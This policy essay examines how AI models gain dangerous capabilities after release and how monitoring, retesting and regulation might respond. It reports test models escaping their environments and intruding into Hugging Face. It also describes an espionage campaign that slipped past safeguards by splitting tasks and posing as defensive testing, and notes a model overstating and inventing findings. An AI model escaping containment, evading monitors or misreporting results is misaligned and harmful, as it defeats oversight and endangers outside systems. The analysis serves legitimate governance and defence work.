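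Goemans and colleagues describe ways a model can gain capabilities after release, and the launch included two of them. A "max" setting gave the strongest version, Sol, more time to reason, and an "ultra" mode divided work among several agents. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete attack by itself "under the conditions tested". OpenAI acknowledged that test thresholds can't cover every way people might combine a model with other tools, and gave this as one reason for strengthening the safeguards and releasing the model in phases.

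A preview gives testers extra weeks with the model and lets them see how real customers use it. OpenAI also promised to reproduce and fix newly discovered bypasses and add them to its ongoing tests. But neither OpenAI nor the government announced what would happen if OpenAI later introduced a mode stronger than "ultra", or if a customer built one. The government's findings from the month before launch are not public, so outsiders cannot compare them with a later test.

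### Incidents before any release

In July, OpenAI confirmed that a model it was testing had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had made similar intrusions. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) puts the number at three. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that some members of Congress called for a government "kill-switch".

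A rule that takes effect at release could not have prevented these incidents. Developers have to run a model to test it, and an agent under test may already have tools, a lot of computing power and a goal. If the barriers around it fail, it can harm outsiders before its developer has decided whether to release it. More thorough testing just before release would come too late, and could add to the danger if it used the same faulty barriers. Companies may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

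The June order partly allows for this by letting developers ask the government to assess models still under development, but developers choose whether and when to ask. To cover such incidents, a rule would have to apply earlier, such as from the first time a developer gives a new model tools that can reach outside systems, and would have to cover the security of the test itself.

### The unpublished August framework

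The White House discussed its testing framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia on 4 August. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework was final, but Forlini wrote that day that it was unclear whether work on it was continuing. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, and CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

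The framework is voluntary and reportedly covers only models with the most advanced hacking abilities. It might therefore exclude a model that could help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country couldn't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers also criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

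Because the framework's text is secret, outsiders can't tell whether an updated model counts as a new one, whether a new tool requires another test, or whether the government may ask for a model back after release. The framework might handle these questions well. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, partly because developers could train models to pass them. They have less reason to hide the rules on when a test is due. For example, publishing a rule that a developer must return for another test after adding computer use would reveal almost nothing about the test.

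In September, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory, so participation remained up to the companies.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also lists protections against AI gaining unintended access to other systems, the problem in the July incidents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also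 planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

The companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

These commitments cover a company's general conduct, so they apply even when no new model is being released. An auditor could ask in March what a company had done about a scaffold published in February, or examine the security of tests on unreleased models. Whether auditors will do this depends on their instructions and access. An auditor who only checks that a company follows its own procedures would find nothing wrong if those procedures never required a retest. The January standards could require retests, but a company that ignored them would be breaking a voluntary promise, and the public might not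 find out unless the auditor's findings were published.

Government testers could provide a separate check, but their independence is in some doubt. By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Independence matters more for a retest than for a first test, because a bad result could force the government to restrict a product that millions of people already use, or explain why it hadn't.

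## Monitoring models after release

An auditor or government tester who wants to retest a released model has to decide which model to test, when, and with which scaffold. Monitoring can help with all three decisions. Developers monitor their models mainly to catch misuse, but the information they collect can also show that a model is more capable than its release tests found.

A provider that examines only accounts that break its rules will miss some of the best evidence of new capabilities, because misuse and new capability don't always appear together. If a fraudster gets a model to write an ordinary phishing email, the provider has found misuse but learned nothing new about the model. If a security company gets the same model to break into the company's own network without human help, the provider learns a great deal from this legitimate use, provided the model failed similar tasks before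 release.

Evidence of new capability can reach a provider or government through four main channels. The delays in the table are rough.

| Channel | What goes in | What signal comes out | Delay | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records and classifiers | Requests, answers and tool use on hosted models | Suspicious accounts, or tasks the model wasn't expected to complete | Seconds for one request, days or weeks for a campaign | The provider |
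| Threat intelligence and incident reports | Evidence from victims, security companies and governments | What attackers achieve in practice, and with which software | Weeks or months, usually after some harm | Security agencies and possible victims, and the provider if anyone can identify the model |
| Public code and leaderboards | New scaffolds, papers and benchmark scores | Gains on ordinary tasks that may carry over to dangerous ones | Days or weeks after publication | The provider's testers |
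| Repeated tests | A deployed model with current scaffolds and token budgets | A score to compare with the one at release | The interval between tests, plus testing time | The provider or a regulator |

The EU code requires its signatories to do some monitoring of this kind, but companies choose most of the methods.

### Usage records and classifiers

Every request to a hosted model passes through its provider's servers. A classifier can check each request and block it within seconds, or flag the account for investigators, who then look at many requests together.

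Investigators have to read many false alarms because serious misuse is rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 involve serious hacking. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Investigators would have to open, on average, more than 100 flagged conversations to find each real case.

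*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) presents a method that Anthropic staff developed to rank such cases. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account has a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of scores for the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact.

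Conventional risk formulas multiply such components, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, so a beginner who had no bad intentions but accidentally got a model to produce working attack code could still get a high score. This makes the score partly a measure of capability. But every account in the study belonged to somebody Anthropic had banned, so the results can't show what law-abiding customers had found the models could do.

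The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic also released stronger models during the year, so the figures don't isolate how much attackers gained from better scaffolds.

The study suggests that monitoring should take scaffolds into account. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. Several low-risk users used more. The group stood out because its scaffold let the model carry out many stages of an attack in sequence, and the catalogue has no entry for that. Anthropic has since updated its classifiers and is developing ways to recognise long autonomous operations.

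### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

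The group had built a scaffold around Claude Code that relied overwhelmingly on ordinary, open-source security tools. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, making perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. The model frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the operators had to check its results.

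The campaign went undetected at first because the operators had divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. They also told Claude it was helping with defensive testing. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. A classifier that judged each request separately would have had little evidence of misuse, but an investigator looking at a whole account could see how the tasks fitted together.

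SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reported after a congressional hearing that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Anthropic then spent ten days establishing the campaign's full extent and banning accounts as it found them, so detection and investigation together could have taken up to about 24 days. That is fast for a complicated investigation but slow compared with the attack, since the model could complete a stage in a few hours. Anthropic published its account on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity.

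Anthropic notified the authorities and, where appropriate, the affected organisations. It improved its classifiers for cyber misuse, began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier, and used the case to inform its policies on cyber harm. Its published list of responses doesn't include a new assessment of what the model could do in a scaffold like the group's, though Anthropic may have done one privately. Its summary of the campaign mentions earlier evaluations in which models' cyber capabilities had doubled in six months, so Anthropic already expected progress, but it was struck by how quickly attackers had used these capabilities at scale.

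No AI developer appears to have published figures on how often monitoring has led to a new capability assessment. A company could report how many times users got unexpectedly strong results from a model, how many of those cases led to a retest, and how many retests changed the model's risk rating. Without such figures, outsiders can count banned accounts but can't tell whether monitoring ever corrects the results of release tests.

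Several security researchers questioned Anthropic's account. CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont criticised the report for describing off-the-shelf techniques and for including no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations look for the same attackers. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt", and described wider doubts about how autonomous the attacks had been. Anthropic corrected its summary the day after publication because it had said the AI made thousands of requests per second. The AI had made thousands of requests in total at its peak, often several per second.

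The criticism about evidence is hard to answer because outsiders would need Anthropic's records to check the estimate that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. The criticism that the techniques were ordinary matters less here. Anthropic agreed that they were, and a scaffold can make a model more dangerous by greatly reducing the human work needed to combine familiar techniques. Even if the estimate is right, the skill of the people who selected the targets, designed the scaffold and checked the model's claims may have accounted for much more than 10 to 20% of the campaign's success.

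### Threat intelligence and incident reports

Security companies and government agencies collect evidence from organisations that attackers have targeted. This evidence can reveal attacks that no AI provider has noticed, but it often arrives after the damage is done. Investigators may also be unable to tell which model an attacker used, because a victim's records usually show what happened on its network and not where the instructions came from.

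In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described such a change in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which covers attacks since September that used "agentic offensive frameworks", scaffolds originally built for authorised security testing. Attackers were combining them with cheap open models or with access to hosted models bought from illegal resellers. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) named Artex as the most prominent framework and said that attackers had reportedly used it against the European Commission in October.

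The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the tools the agents used gave a typical attacker no new capability. Yet it also described the frameworks as "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true if the uplift lies in speed, cost and persistence. A danger threshold based only on whether a model can carry out a certain kind of attack would miss this change. Monitors would also need to track the cost of a successful attack and the hours of human work it takes.

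Security companies have seen this software improve older models too. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents. CrowdStrike's Eric Loui said that good scaffolds can turn even easily available models such as DeepSeek's into powerful hacking tools, and that "the safeguards are easy to overcome". In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

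On 3 November, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks going back to September. The two statements don't conflict because they concern different things, but organisations that waited for the public warning lost about two months of response time.

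AI providers also contribute threat intelligence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found that the method used in the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. PentAGI, a publicly available framework, reproduces much of the same scaffold. A provider that had retested its models with a scaffold like the 2025 group's could have learned early what many more attackers would soon be able to do.

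All the cyber misuse in that report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on the stronger Fable and Mythos models and pointed to their safeguards. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out only in June, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it detected. This pattern is another reason to keep retesting older and less capable models.

### Public code and leaderboards

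A useful scaffold often appears in public before anyone detects an attack that uses it. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch code repositories, research papers, social media and agent leaderboards such as Cybench for cybersecurity and SWE-bench for programming. If someone gets an unexpectedly high score from an existing model, the developer can try the same method on its own dangerous-capability tests.

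This could give testers very early notice, as Carlini's scaffold did on CORE-Bench. But a higher score on a programming test doesn't mean that a model has become better at hacking, so the developer has to run another test to find out.

The popularity of CyberStrikeAI, another framework that attackers adopted, could have been a warning to developers. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the project had more than 7,400 stars, which users give to projects they like, and 1,300 forks, or separate copies, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The figures come from a copy of the project's page archived on 10 October, about seven weeks before its owner withdrew the project. Popularity doesn't measure danger, but it would have been an easy way to choose which scaffolds to test first.

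*AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (YAC News, 2026) reports on the Dutch cyber security agency's test of Artex, a public framework. The agency found that Artex could take over a server running an outdated version of GitLab, a tool for managing code, in 35 minutes and for €2. A well-maintained server would have been harder to attack. Even so, the test told defenders how long such an attack takes and how much it costs, which they couldn't have learned from the number of downloads.

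This channel works badly for scaffolds that people keep private. Leaderboards also show the best result that somebody chose to submit, so a model's low score may only mean that nobody has tried hard to get a higher one.

### Repeated tests of deployed models

Repeated tests measure capability directly and can do so before anyone causes harm. To learn how much a new scaffold adds, testers should run the same version of a model on the same tasks with both the old and the new scaffold. If the provider has updated the model since the last test, testers who run only the new scaffold can't tell whether the scaffold or the update raised the score. Rerunning the old scaffold shows whether the model has changed.

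The delay depends mainly on the testing schedule, but testers can shorten it by running an extra test in response to information from the other channels, for instance when a new framework becomes popular or investigators see an agent complete an unusually long attack.

AISI's tests on Zero Energy were the first of the two OpenAI models on that network, rather than repeats, but they still led to a public response. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

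That advice went to possible victims, who can act on a test result without access to the model. A developer can use the same result to strengthen the model's safeguards or restrict who can use it. A testing body therefore needs to know in advance whom to tell. Informing only the developer may leave hospitals and companies exposed, while publishing everything at once may show attackers which methods work before the developer has responded.

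### What providers can't see

Nobody can directly monitor all the users of an open-weight model. Threat intelligence may later reveal what attackers have done with private copies, and anyone can test the model with new scaffolds.

Providers of hosted models agree not to keep some business customers' prompts and answers. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't search old conversations after they learn of a new kind of attack. The same problem arises when a provider deletes records after a fixed period. If it keeps them for 30 days, it may have lost the evidence of the first attempts by the time it hears of an attack method.

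Attackers can also hide behind somebody else's account. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals stole an access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Illegal resellers also make users hard to identify, because one account may serve many unrelated people. Cutting off a reseller stops all its users for a while, but they can buy access elsewhere.

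A group that spreads its work across several companies' models is harder still to detect. One model might write code, another might analyse documents, and a model on the group's own computers might do whatever the hosted ones refuse. Each provider would see only a small, perhaps harmless part of the work. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how Claude was used in the 2025 campaign. Companies can compare suspicious addresses, payment details and patterns of activity, but they must do so without sharing their customers' private conversations.

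Privacy is a greater obstacle to monitoring capability than to monitoring misuse. A company that looks for misuse can limit its investigators to suspicious accounts. To find new capabilities, it would also want to study successful work by honest customers, including security firms whose records may describe their clients' weaknesses. Most people who use a model for medical or legal questions would reasonably object if staff read their conversations to see how capable the model had become.

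Providers could reduce this intrusion by recording less. An automated system could note that an agent had completed a security task, how many steps it took and whether a person helped, and then delete the text. The provider could see whether long unaided successes were becoming more common without learning whose they were. But automated systems misjudge some conversations, and nobody can check a surprising result once the text is gone. To investigate one, the provider could repeat the task in its own test or ask customers to volunteer their records. Cloud companies could also watch for unusual use of rented computers, though Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring the content of that use at the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable.

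### Recalling a model

A hosted model works only while its provider keeps answering requests, so the provider can withdraw it from everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, or replace it with an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The provider can also take smaller steps, such as switching off a tool, lowering the token limit or restricting the model to vetted customers. Monitoring a hosted model is therefore worthwhile even if the evidence arrives weeks late.

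Withdrawing a model takes it away from honest customers, who may have built their own systems around it. Attackers keep any data they have stolen and any code the model has written for them, and they can connect their scaffold to another model. If monitoring shows that the scaffold accounts for most of the danger, withdrawing one model may only delay attackers.

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run them without the developer, so a recall can't disable private copies. The developer can delete the original download page, and a regulator can order websites and cloud companies to stop offering the model, but these steps would only make the model harder for new users to find and run.

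Scaffolds are also hard to withdraw after release, as CyberStrikeAI shows. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company that had acquired the project in September 2026, permanently removed it from GitHub and other sites in November because attackers were abusing it. The Hacker News found that independent copies were still available. ThreatBook could warn users that these copies might be unsafe, but it could not switch them off.

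For an open-weight model that has become more dangerous, monitoring therefore mainly helps the people attackers might target. These people can respond with standard security practice, which the NCSC judged would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Current frameworks are also noisy on a network, which helps defenders spot them, though the NCSC warned that future ones may be stealthier. The developer can't undo the release, but it can use what monitoring finds to decide whether to publish the weights of its next model.

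## Alternatives to approving a single model version

Rules built around one approved version often leave it unclear who must respond when monitoring shows that a released model can do more than its tests suggested, particularly if an outsider made the improvement. Researchers and regulators have therefore proposed attaching duties to alternatives such as a planned range of versions, the company behind the models, or the computing services they run on. The table compares six designs.

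| Design | Who or what it covers | What sets off a duty | Later gains it could catch | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance approval of changes | A planned range of versions | A change by the provider | Planned retraining, tools and token budgets | Providers can't plan for what outsiders will do |
| Entity-based rules | Companies that spend heavily on AI development | Regular dates and major decisions | Any gain the company finds, even in an old model | They miss gains made elsewhere |
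| System rules | Builders of unusually capable systems | A large improvement over the underlying model | Scaffolds, tools and narrow fine-tuning | There are too many builders to check |
| Agent rules | Agents and the people who run them | A request for access, or an action | New tools, and agents working together | Criminals won't identify their agents |
| Cloud oversight | Computing services and hosted models | Unusual or suspicious use | Extra inference compute | Privacy, and private computers |
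| Societal resilience | Possible targets | Nothing tied to a model | Any, including gains in open-weight models | It is slow, costly and incomplete |

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordinarily requires a new application before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This suits "locked" software, which stays the same in use, but it discourages manufacturers from retraining a model as they collect more patient data. In 2019 the FDA suggested that manufacturers could describe future changes in the original application. Congress made this law in December 2022.

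FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version August 2025) explains what such a plan should contain. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, describes how it will collect data, retrain the software, test each change and inform users, and assesses the benefits and risks. The plan also sets the test scores a new version must reach. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking further authorisation. A significant change that isn't in the plan, or that fails one of its tests, will probably need a new application. If a manufacturer departs from the plan and still sells the device, FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

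FDA recommends limiting a change plan to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These changes must stay within the device's intended use. FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, but suggests limiting how far those updates can go. Many devices reach the US market by comparison with an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version FDA reviewed, before any changes were made under the plan, to prevent gradual drift.

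*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made this way to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The manufacturer also had to confirm that the new version did no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

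FDA officials stressed in an industry webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that the plans are optional. Most manufacturers still don't use them. Of the 168 AI devices FDA authorised in 2024, 28 had a plan, 15 of them in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

The EU AI Act similarly requires no new assessment for planned changes to high-risk systems that keep learning. EU medical device law has no such rule yet. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell static versions, and that a proposed reform would introduce change plans. But manufacturers of innovative devices often can't anticipate the changes they will want.

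Change plans work for software like Fibresolve because it has one use, testers can compare its answers with established diagnoses, and only the manufacturer changes it. General models have many uses, and *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models in Health* (2025) finds that even within medicine, this breadth makes a language model's intended use harder to describe.

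Suppose the provider in the earlier hacking example wrote a change plan anyway. The provider might ask for permission to add computer use, raise the token limit to 100 million and fine-tune the model every month, as long as the model completed fewer than 50 of the 100 hacking tasks after each change. That would leave a margin of 10 tasks below the danger threshold of 60. The plan would work well for the provider's own updates, but it wouldn't cover a programmer's scaffold that lets the model complete 55 tasks, because the provider didn't make that change.

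The maker of a diagnostic device also has an incentive to get the best performance from its software, because it has to show that the software works well. A provider testing for dangerous capabilities has the opposite incentive, since it has to show that its model performs badly, which is easier with an old scaffold and a small budget. A change plan for a general model would therefore need rules on elicitation that a plan for a device like Fibresolve doesn't need.

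In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper, which is not guidance, on medical devices that use generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the FDA paper contains 26 questions, on subjects including monitoring after release, agents, and "foundation models", the general models on which other companies build products. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA paper suggests that manufacturers could rerun benchmarks on modified devices, but it doesn't specify what evidence they need when an AI judge has selected the modification.

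FDA also proposed that developers of foundation models could voluntarily give it confidential files about their models. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a gel capsule maker that may not want to share its recipe with the drug companies that buy its capsules but can share it with the regulator. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a file wouldn't authorise the model for any use, and that device makers would still have to prove their own products safe and effective. A file could help FDA understand a device built on a hosted model that another company can update at any time, but only if that company kept the file current. FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as offering competing views.

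### Regulating the company

Caputo (2025) warns that rules based on tracking large training runs will work less well as progress comes from other sources. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the company instead. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect the list of such companies to change much more slowly than the technology.

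A spending threshold avoids some awkward questions about compute. With a compute threshold, legislators have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computation used to generate artificial training data. If a model above the threshold discovers a much more efficient design, they also have to decide whether the rules cover a smaller model that uses it. A law could instead apply to any model with dangerous capabilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies would then have a reason not to look for those capabilities.

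The design also makes it less important to define what counts as a new model. A covered company would disclose at regular intervals whether it had discovered major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model or system it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between these disclosures, it would report any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, whether the decision involved a new model, a change to an old one, or the integration of an existing model into a new system.

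If a company learned that a public scaffold had raised an old model's score from 46 to 55, it would have to consider reporting this at the next regular date, even if it had not changed the model. It could still argue that nine points wasn't a major gain. But because it would also have to describe its tests, outsiders or officials could see whether it had tested the model with any recent scaffolds. SB 53 would not require a new transparency report in this case, because it requires one only for a new or substantially modified version.

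Company-level rules can also cover dangers that no test of a model would find, such as a spy who steals a training method or an employee who sabotages safety checks. The White House Accord's voluntary commitments on audits and board oversight apply to companies as a whole. Lawfare describes a stricter approach under consideration in the US executive branch, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Companies could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body, or that the body would regulate too heavily.

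Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drugmaker's actions rarely make a drug riskier once it has left the factory. The bank comparison suits hosted models, which depend on the company's continuing work. An open-weight model is in one respect more like the drug, because its developer can no longer control the copies, but other people can make those copies more dangerous more easily than they could a drug.

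A company might try to avoid entity-based rules by splitting its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could deal with this, as they already do in banking and labour law, especially since so few companies are near the frontier. They are less confident about what to do if models well behind the frontier can help make biological weapons. They think entity-based rules would still be necessary in that case, but admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risks.

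### Duties for builders of capable systems

Goemans and colleagues suggest that a company should take some responsibility for safety when its system is significantly more capable than the model inside it. They have in mind third-party coding assistants and general-purpose agents, particularly those optimised for programming, AI research or cybersecurity. The company knows its scaffold and can test the finished system, which the model's developer may never have seen. AISLE, whose system found twelve flaws in OpenSSL, would be an obvious candidate for this responsibility.

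The duty would depend on a measured improvement. For example, a regulator might require a builder to run dangerous-capability tests if its system beat the developer's published result by 10 points on a standard set of hacking tasks. The developer would have to publish the scaffold and token budget it used to get its score, because a builder can't otherwise tell how much its system has added. Goemans and colleagues make the related suggestion that developers issue detailed model cards and explain the limits of their tests.

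Most applications add little to a model's most advanced abilities, so rules for every builder would impose large costs for little benefit. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, which regulated the use of AI in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write a risk management plan, because the site's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. A rule limited to unusually capable systems would avoid most of this burden, but a regulator would first have to find those systems among a huge number of ordinary ones. A free scaffold like Artex may also have no company behind it that could run the tests.

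System rules would also move some responsibility from model developers to their customers. Most of the researchers who made this proposal work for Google DeepMind, which would benefit from that shift. But they want developers to keep assessing the risks that standard scaffolds and extra inference compute create.

### Identifying agents and limiting their access

Another approach is to regulate what an agent may do, however capable its model is. An agent could have a unique identifier linked to the person or company responsible for it. The services it uses could check its identity, limit it to certain files or payments, and record its actions. The same limits would apply if somebody gave the agent a better scaffold. For example, a bank that lets an agent pay bills of up to £200 doesn't need to know which model is choosing the payments.

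These rules would also help with problems that tests of a single model miss. Goemans and colleagues mention that agents can fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude, and they want researchers to test groups of agents together. After such a problem, identifiers could help investigators work out which agents were involved.

Honest operators would follow the rules, but criminals would have little reason to register an agent or would steal somebody else's identifier. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign lied to Claude about who it was, and illegal resellers already hide who is using hosted models. Identification would stop such people only if important services refused unidentified agents. That would be reasonable for a bank or a DNA supplier, but much more intrusive if every website did the same.

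### Oversight by cloud and model providers

Cloud companies and providers of hosted models can see some of the computation people use, so they could look for capability gains that depend on it. In a taxonomy published in September 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing models while they run. The table groups them by purpose.

| Purpose | Example | Deployable now | In 2 to 3 years | In 5 to 10 years | Speculative |
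|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Counting the tokens in each request | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification | Proving that a request ran in protected hardware | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Enforcement | Restricting an agent's tools | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fifteen mechanisms are rated deployable, which means that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. This doesn't mean that a regulator could rely on them. Providers already count tokens to bill customers, for instance, and reporting a capability test counts as deployable even if nobody independent has checked the result. Ansari assigned the ratings from published research and the documents of four providers. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

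Ansari found the mechanisms much less effective after considering who might try to defeat them. None was adequate against a state that runs a model itself. Fine-tuning can remove controls inside a model, such as its refusals, although checks on customers and tools may remain. The taxonomy mainly covers commercial services, and many of the mechanisms lose their effectiveness when people run an open-weight model on their own computers.

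If the testers stopped at 50 million tokens per task, a provider could still use token counts to flag any customer who regularly exceeded that limit, since the release tests would provide little evidence of what the model could do for that customer. The provider could then run its own tests with a larger budget, without reading the customer's work.

Finding misuse is harder. Goemans and colleagues suggest that providers combine signals, inspecting particular records only if a classifier has flagged dangerous content and the customer's computing use has also risen sharply. Verified users with a legitimate purpose could be exempt. But they doubt that dangerous uses will always need enough computing to stand out. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest attack on AISI's hardest simulated network cost about $50, too little to attract attention.

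Rules requiring cloud companies to verify their customers could make investigations easier. In a companion study of hardware, Ansari rated such checks feasible in the near term and noted that billing records already show how much computing each customer uses. But a customer can still divide work among several companies or countries, so the companies would have to share information. Identity checks and shared records would add to the privacy problems of monitoring.

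### Preparing for gains nobody can prevent

Some improvements will escape all of these rules, especially those people make privately to downloaded models. Societal resilience means limiting the harm from such improvements by protecting possible targets and helping them recover. It doesn't depend on knowing which model an attacker has or when somebody improved it.

For example, a model may help somebody design a dangerous pathogen, but that person still needs physical materials. Goemans and colleagues point to a US policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies with robust screening. This requirement makes an attack harder even if nobody notices the model's new capability. A buyer without federal funding could still look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so the protection depends on how many suppliers do.

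In cybersecurity, resilience mostly means the standard security practice the NCSC recommends. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the best defences to include advanced AI models, so restricting those models too tightly could leave targets less protected. AISI's research programme on resilience also studies risks from many agents acting at once, such as financial instability.

The costs of resilience fall on hospitals, water companies and other organisations that had no part in building the models. Many of them are slow to replace old equipment, and attackers may need only one that still uses it. Resilience also does little for the first victims of an attack nobody expected. It is therefore a poor reason to release a model its developer already believes is too dangerous.

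### Whether the alternatives are practical

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that critics may consider these designs premature. Company licensing could protect established developers from new competitors. Audits and internal committees could produce paperwork without changing any decisions. Several incomplete schemes could spread scarce experts too thinly and leave companies facing a patchwork of rules. The shortage of experts is a serious concern, since the EU's AI Office had only 36 people in its evaluation unit when enforcement began.

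Legislators could reduce the burden on smaller firms by covering only companies that spend above a high threshold, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, though this would also exempt a small firm that built a very dangerous system. Ansari describes a proposal by O'Keefe and Frazier that some rules take effect only once AI can automate enough compliance work to make compliance affordable. A small builder might then run a standard set of tests automatically whenever it changed its scaffold. The tests would still have to be good enough to justify the effort.

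Critics can also argue that the model remains the most practical point of control. Few companies can train the most capable models, each can withhold a model from release, and a scaffold still depends on the model inside it. A regulator with a small staff will learn more by examining ten leading models than by searching for ten dangerous systems among thousands of applications.

Goemans and colleagues largely accept this. They want the other designs to complement model-level rules, which they expect to remain important, and they concede that some practical obstacles may be insurmountable. But they think further effort spent on the model may achieve less as more capability gains come from outside it, and that governments that wait until model-level rules have clearly failed will have no alternative ready.

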